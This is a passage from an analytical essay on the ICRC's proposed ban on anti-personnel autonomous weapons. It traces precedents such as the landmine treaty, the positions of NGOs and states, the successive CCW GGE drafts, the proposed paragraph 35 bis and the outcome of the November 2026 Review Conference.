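Some states consider national measures sufficient. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and the ICRC concedes that rigorous reviews should lead to many of the limits it wants.

Each state reviews its own weapons according to its own reading of the law, and those readings differ. SIPRI (2021) found that states and independent experts disagreed about how, and to what extent, existing IHL limits autonomous weapons. Boulanin, Davison and their co-authors had already recommended that states clarify this before deciding where they needed new rules. Weapons that learn are also harder to review. The ICRC says a state must review such a weapon again if its software changes how it selects targets.

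A treaty could settle such disagreements, but the proposed ban would do more than clarify the law. It would forbid some attacks that are probably lawful today, such as one in which the weapon spends five minutes searching a trench full of soldiers who are firing. The ICRC accepts this. In its view, states have never limited disarmament treaties to weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and have also weighed a weapon's military usefulness against its humanitarian, legal and ethical risks. Anyone who objects that existing law is enough therefore has to show that the risks are small or that the weapons are too useful to give up, not merely that some uses are lawful.

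### The landmine precedent

Anti-personnel mines are the ICRC's main example of states banning a weapon that its victims set off. States first restricted mines in a CCW protocol of 1980. In 1996 they added stricter rules, including requirements for fences and monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. Most states still thought this inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC wants the same division between autonomous weapons that target people and those that target objects, and the mine treaty shows that states can write it into law.

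Mines are a less reliable guide to the harm autonomous weapons might cause. Many mines stay in the ground for years after the fighting and kill farmers and children, whereas a munition with fuel for 40 minutes does not. States also banned mines after seeing the injuries they caused, while the ICRC wants states to act on autonomous weapons beforehand. A closer precedent for this is the ban on blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC argues that full compliance was possible because armies had no such weapons to give up.

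The history of the mine ban does not suggest that the strongest armies would join a ban on autonomous weapons either. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the 1997 treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. The ICRC itself says that military powers are reluctant to renounce mines before their potential adversaries do. They would probably be even more reluctant to renounce autonomous weapons, which are likely to offer much greater military advantages.

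### Police forces and armed groups

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) adds two arguments that do not depend on how soldiers surrender. If companies develop anti-personnel autonomous weapons for war, police and other security forces may use them too. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a much stricter standard than the one for attacking enemy soldiers. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons likely to be incompatible with that standard. This is persuasive because a police officer normally has to consider whether the particular person could be stopped in some other way.

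The other argument is that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify the weapons. A treaty between states would not stop a group from building its own from commercial parts, but it could reduce the number of finished weapons available to steal or buy if it banned development as well as use. The ICRC refers to experience with other weapons, but does not estimate the size of this effect.

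### Whether anyone already uses such weapons

In 2021 the ICRC wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody was using anti-personnel autonomous weapons other than mines. It has based its proposal on this lack of use ever since, and in its August 2026 paper it still discusses what would happen if someone developed such weapons.

There is some evidence against this. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had pursued retreating fighters with drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel said some of these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had selected and killed a person on its own. The ICRC's 2025 paper cites the panel's report in a footnote on military trends but does not discuss the incident. Developers were already offering autonomous sentry guns by 2021, so a treaty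 would also come too late to prevent all development, even if armies have not yet adopted the weapons.

Outsiders will find it hard to confirm the first use. Davison told Byrne that new reports of increasingly autonomous weapons appeared every week, and that it was often unclear how the weapons worked or whether they were autonomous yet. A drone's wreckage may not show whether a pilot chose the soldier it hit. The ICRC's claim is best taken to mean that it knows of no confirmed use. If investigators confirmed one, the ICRC could no longer appeal to present practice, but a soldier trying to surrender to such a weapon would be in just as much danger.

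## 2021–2026: How states and NGOs received the proposal

In November 2019, eighteen months before the ICRC called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the British NGO Article 36 called for one in a policy note by Maya Brehm on the targeting of people. Article 36 promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Brehm quoted the ICRC's suggestion that ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out these weapons, and went further by arguing that they should be prohibited.

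### What the NGOs argued

Many of Brehm's reasons match the ICRC's. She doubted that anyone could encode a category such as *hors de combat* in software, and argued that the people who decide on an attack must remain free to spare someone who fits the description of a valid target.

Brehm went beyond the ICRC by questioning whether an army could make the weapons safe by clearing an area of people, controlling who enters it, and using the weapons only there. She feared that anyone still inside would have to show that he was not a target, although the law requires the attacker to establish that he is. Boulanin, Davison and their co-authors later worried about soldiers who surrender inside such a zone, but Brehm's objection also covers civilians. For example, a man too ill to leave his village when the army evacuates it keeps his full legal protection, but a weapon set up for an empty village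 might still strike him.

Brehm's note also discussed discrimination, using the example of "signature strikes", drone attacks on men who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities are unknown. Critics say that such categories weaken the protection of civilian men of military age. People were involved in all of these strikes, so human involvement does not prevent strikes based on a bad profile. Autonomy could still make the problem worse, because nobody would look at the particular man before the weapon fired.

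The coalition Stop Killer Robots has made this a larger part of its case. Its *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* argues that autonomous weapons aimed at people inherently involve "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data. The ICRC objects to target profiles on much the same grounds. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots added that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, and that a specific ban would "remove the possibility of such biased automated killing". The risk of bias is a good reason to keep these weapons out of cities and away from the police. It is a weaker reason to ban them in a trench where everyone wears the enemy's uniform, so it could not justify the whole ban by itself.

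Other NGOs wanted the same prohibition as part of a wider treaty. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the coalition, asked states to ban the development, production and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It also wanted to ban all weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) also lists weapons that target people among those a treaty should prohibit.

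Article 36 welcomed the ICRC's position a week after its announcement, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. It particularly liked the combination of prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the rest, and hoped that governments would now stop talking past each other. It also took the UN panel's report on Libya as a "clear indication" that weapons in urgent need of regulation were coming into use, though the ICRC was more cautious.

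### Which states support the ban

*The Political Landscape* (2025) reports that in April 2025, 129 states supported a binding treaty, 12 opposed one and 54 were undecided. The figures come from Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks state positions. The group's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives the number in favour as 130.

Neither figure measures support for a ban on targeting people, because a state can want a treaty that bans only unpredictable weapons, or one that does little more than restate existing law. At a UN meeting in May 2025, many states called for a treaty and most advocated a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The ICRC's other proposed prohibition, on autonomous weapons designed to target people, has received less support.

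The German army was an early supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons against people. In an October 2019 position paper, which Article 36 discusses, it raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against persons and suggested that prohibiting the lethal ones would be enough to prevent undesirable systems. Brehm, who saw a ban on weapons against people as only a minimum, thought this much too narrow because it left out weapons against tanks, aircraft and ships, as well as multi-purpose and "less-lethal" ones. An army's paper is not necessarily its government's policy, but this one suggests that the ban can appeal to armed forces that want few rules on other autonomous weapons.

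Some states have asked for a broader ban than the ICRC did. In August 2021 Human Rights Watch listed 31 countries that demanded a ban on killer robots, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. The list also included China, which wanted to ban only their use. A general ban would presumably cover weapons that target people, but the 31 countries would not necessarily all accept the ICRC's distinction between people and objects, or insist on an anti-personnel ban if they could not get a general one.

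Austria and Brazil have since backed negotiations on a draft text that contains no such ban, from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They called the draft a "sufficient basis" for fulfilling the group's mandate, saying its elements were coherent and drew on the CCW's existing protocols and the group's earlier conclusions. Two months later 44 states submitted the statement as a working paper, *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), which praised the draft's "two-tier" approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others.

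By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states willing to negotiate on this text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Some of the 76 had not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument.

These states' support for the draft does not mean they have rejected the ban. In *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcomed the 42-country statement even though the draft did not prohibit systems that target people, and urged states to address this gap during negotiations. Sierra Leone wants a binding instrument and also sees the draft as a foundation. But according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate warned against weakening protections too early, because "what we preserve now will shape the starting point" for negotiations. This reasoning suggests that a ban missing from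 the draft would start at a disadvantage.

Russia and the United States resist new binding law. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia considers existing international humanitarian law sufficient and wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Both probably find the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons the least acceptable part of the ICRC's proposal, because the ICRC says this ban would add to existing law.

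Few states oppose a treaty, but those that do are very active in the talks. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's session in March 2026, with Russia speaking the most. Thirteen of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

### The drafts without a ban

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a new treaty. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, they wanted states to conclude negotiations by the end of 2026. Later in 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE the weaker task of formulating "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

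The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. In a United Nations transcript, he described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. None of the versions below prohibited weapons that target people, though several limited the types of target.

| Version | Ban on targeting people | Limit on targets |
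|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | None | A duty to limit the types of target |
| November 2024 | None | Military objectives by nature |
| May 2025 | None | Military objectives by nature |
| December 2025 | None | "Military objects" |
| July 2026 (draft report) | None | No limit to military objectives by nature |

Article 36 asked for the ban from the start. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), which lists Elizabeth Minor and Richard Moyes as contacts, objected in detail to that version of the text. The text called on states to check their data for unwanted bias. Article 36 replied that nobody should die because a check had failed, and that only a categorical prohibition would do. It also predicted that states would weaken the text, that agreement was unlikely, and that any treaty would have to come from outside the CCW.

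The limit to military objectives by nature came closer to what the ICRC wanted. Article 36 read it as an attempt to deal with the problems of anti-personnel weapons in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025). If an army may use an autonomous weapon only against objects such as tanks and radars, it may not use one against a soldier on foot. But the limit restricts only use, so a company could still develop a weapon that recognises people, and an army could stockpile it.

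By December 2025 the limit was looser. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that states "should" restrict use to "military objects". This is only a recommendation, and "military objects" could include a civilian bus while soldiers are travelling in it. The same draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC got much of its prohibition on unpredictable weapons into the text because states could present it as an application of existing law. The ethical case had less influence on the draft, which repeats the Martens Clause and asks for "due regard for ethical considerations" without explaining what that would rule out.

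In March 2026, states argued over the more basic question of whether to use the term "human control" at all. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the United States rejected the term and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Some delegations objected that human control does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges, not whether the words are old. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations deleted one paragraph after another.

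Varella links the American position to a dispute earlier in the year between the US government and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its model run fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for this. His objection, unlike Davison's, would no longer apply if these systems became reliable enough.

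### Paragraph 35 bis

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC called the latest draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would again restrict use to military objectives by nature. The other, a new paragraph 35 bis, would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's paragraph begins "It is prohibited in all circumstances", which leaves no exception for a battlefield without civilians or for a five-minute search over an enemy trench. It prohibits acts "to develop and use" the weapons, by which the ICRC presumably means that either is forbidden, though "or" would be clearer in a treaty. Unlike Human Rights Watch's 2021 version, the paragraph does not mention production. It also omits stockpiling and transfer, which the December 2025 draft restricts only for weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

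The ban keeps the words "designed or used" from the 2021 recommendation. One of the two ways a weapon can fall under it is by being "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. This wording would cover a sentry gun that fires at anything moving like a person, even if the gun has no image of a person to match.

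The other test is whether the weapon's target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". This covers software that looks for a human outline, a heat signature or a face. A tank's profile does not represent a person, so the ban would not cover weapons that target tanks, even with crews inside, as the ICRC intends.

A motorcycle is a harder case. A profile that includes the rider's heat and outline represents a person, but a weapon whose profile consists only of the machine may kill the same rider without breaking paragraph 35 bis. The ICRC's other addition would then matter, because a motorcycle is not usually a military objective by nature. The two proposals therefore work better together.

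Both depend on the definition of an autonomous weapon, which in the December 2025 draft is a system that identifies, selects and engages a target "without intervention by a human operator". The draft no longer has the sentence from the July 2024 version that expressly included weapons needing only nominal human input after activation. An army might therefore argue that its weapon fell outside the ban because an operator pressed a button before each strike, even if he had only a second to look at the screen. Davison's demand for effective human deliberation would rule out this arrangement, but paragraph 35 bis might not.

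### The appeal of August 2026 and the GGE's report

On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted them as saying, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they asked for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel ones. But they also said that the GGE's work "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations.

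The ICRC took a calculated risk by calling the draft sufficient without the ban, because this made it easier for states to treat the ban as optional. Refusing to support any draft without the ban would have divided the states that wanted a treaty and helped those that did not. The ICRC wrote in its own working paper that leaving out the ban significantly undermined the draft's effectiveness.

The GGE's last session under its old mandate began on 31 August. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption of the group's report to 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) places the agreement on Saturday, a day later. AFP called the text a first step towards possible treaty talks, but campaigners accused leading countries of stalling. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes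 the report as heavily watered down. Because the group was weakening its text to reach consensus, it was very unlikely to add a new prohibition.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva. The main proposal was to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

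Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiations. The figure is lower than Automated Decision Research's 130, which includes every state that has expressed support since it began monitoring. Neither figure measures support for the ICRC's anti-personnel ban.

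Numbers could not decide the matter, because the CCW works by consensus. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank:

- By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets, the diplomatic sign for disputed words. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. It would mostly specify and codify existing law.
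- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference gave the GGE until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and postponed the decision on its legal status. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". An instrument is more definite than the "elements" the group had to produce under its previous mandate. But the loss of the word "prohibitions" may matter as much to the ICRC's proposal as the loss of "negotiate". Supporters of paragraph 35 bis can still propose it, but the mandate no longer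 commits anyone to include a prohibition. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots complained that the decision delays a ban on anti-personnel systems.

In his explainer, which dates from after May 2021, Davison was confident that states would agree on new international rules. By December 2026 they had not done so, and the deadline that Guterres and Spoljaric had set in 2023 was about to pass. He may yet be right, since the new mandate has two years to run. Later counts also support his remark to Byrne that most states wanted binding rules, though a single state can still block them in the CCW.

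Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now turn to another forum. Article 36 gave the same advice in 2024, suggesting the UN General Assembly. A treaty from another forum could include paragraph 35 bis without Russian or American consent, though neither country would probably sign it. Its supporters would first have to find out how many of the states that want a treaty also want this ban.

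On 3 December 2026, twelve days after the conference ended, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published another piece on the question, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. Its subtitle refers to "the urgent need to revisit a specific prohibition" on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.
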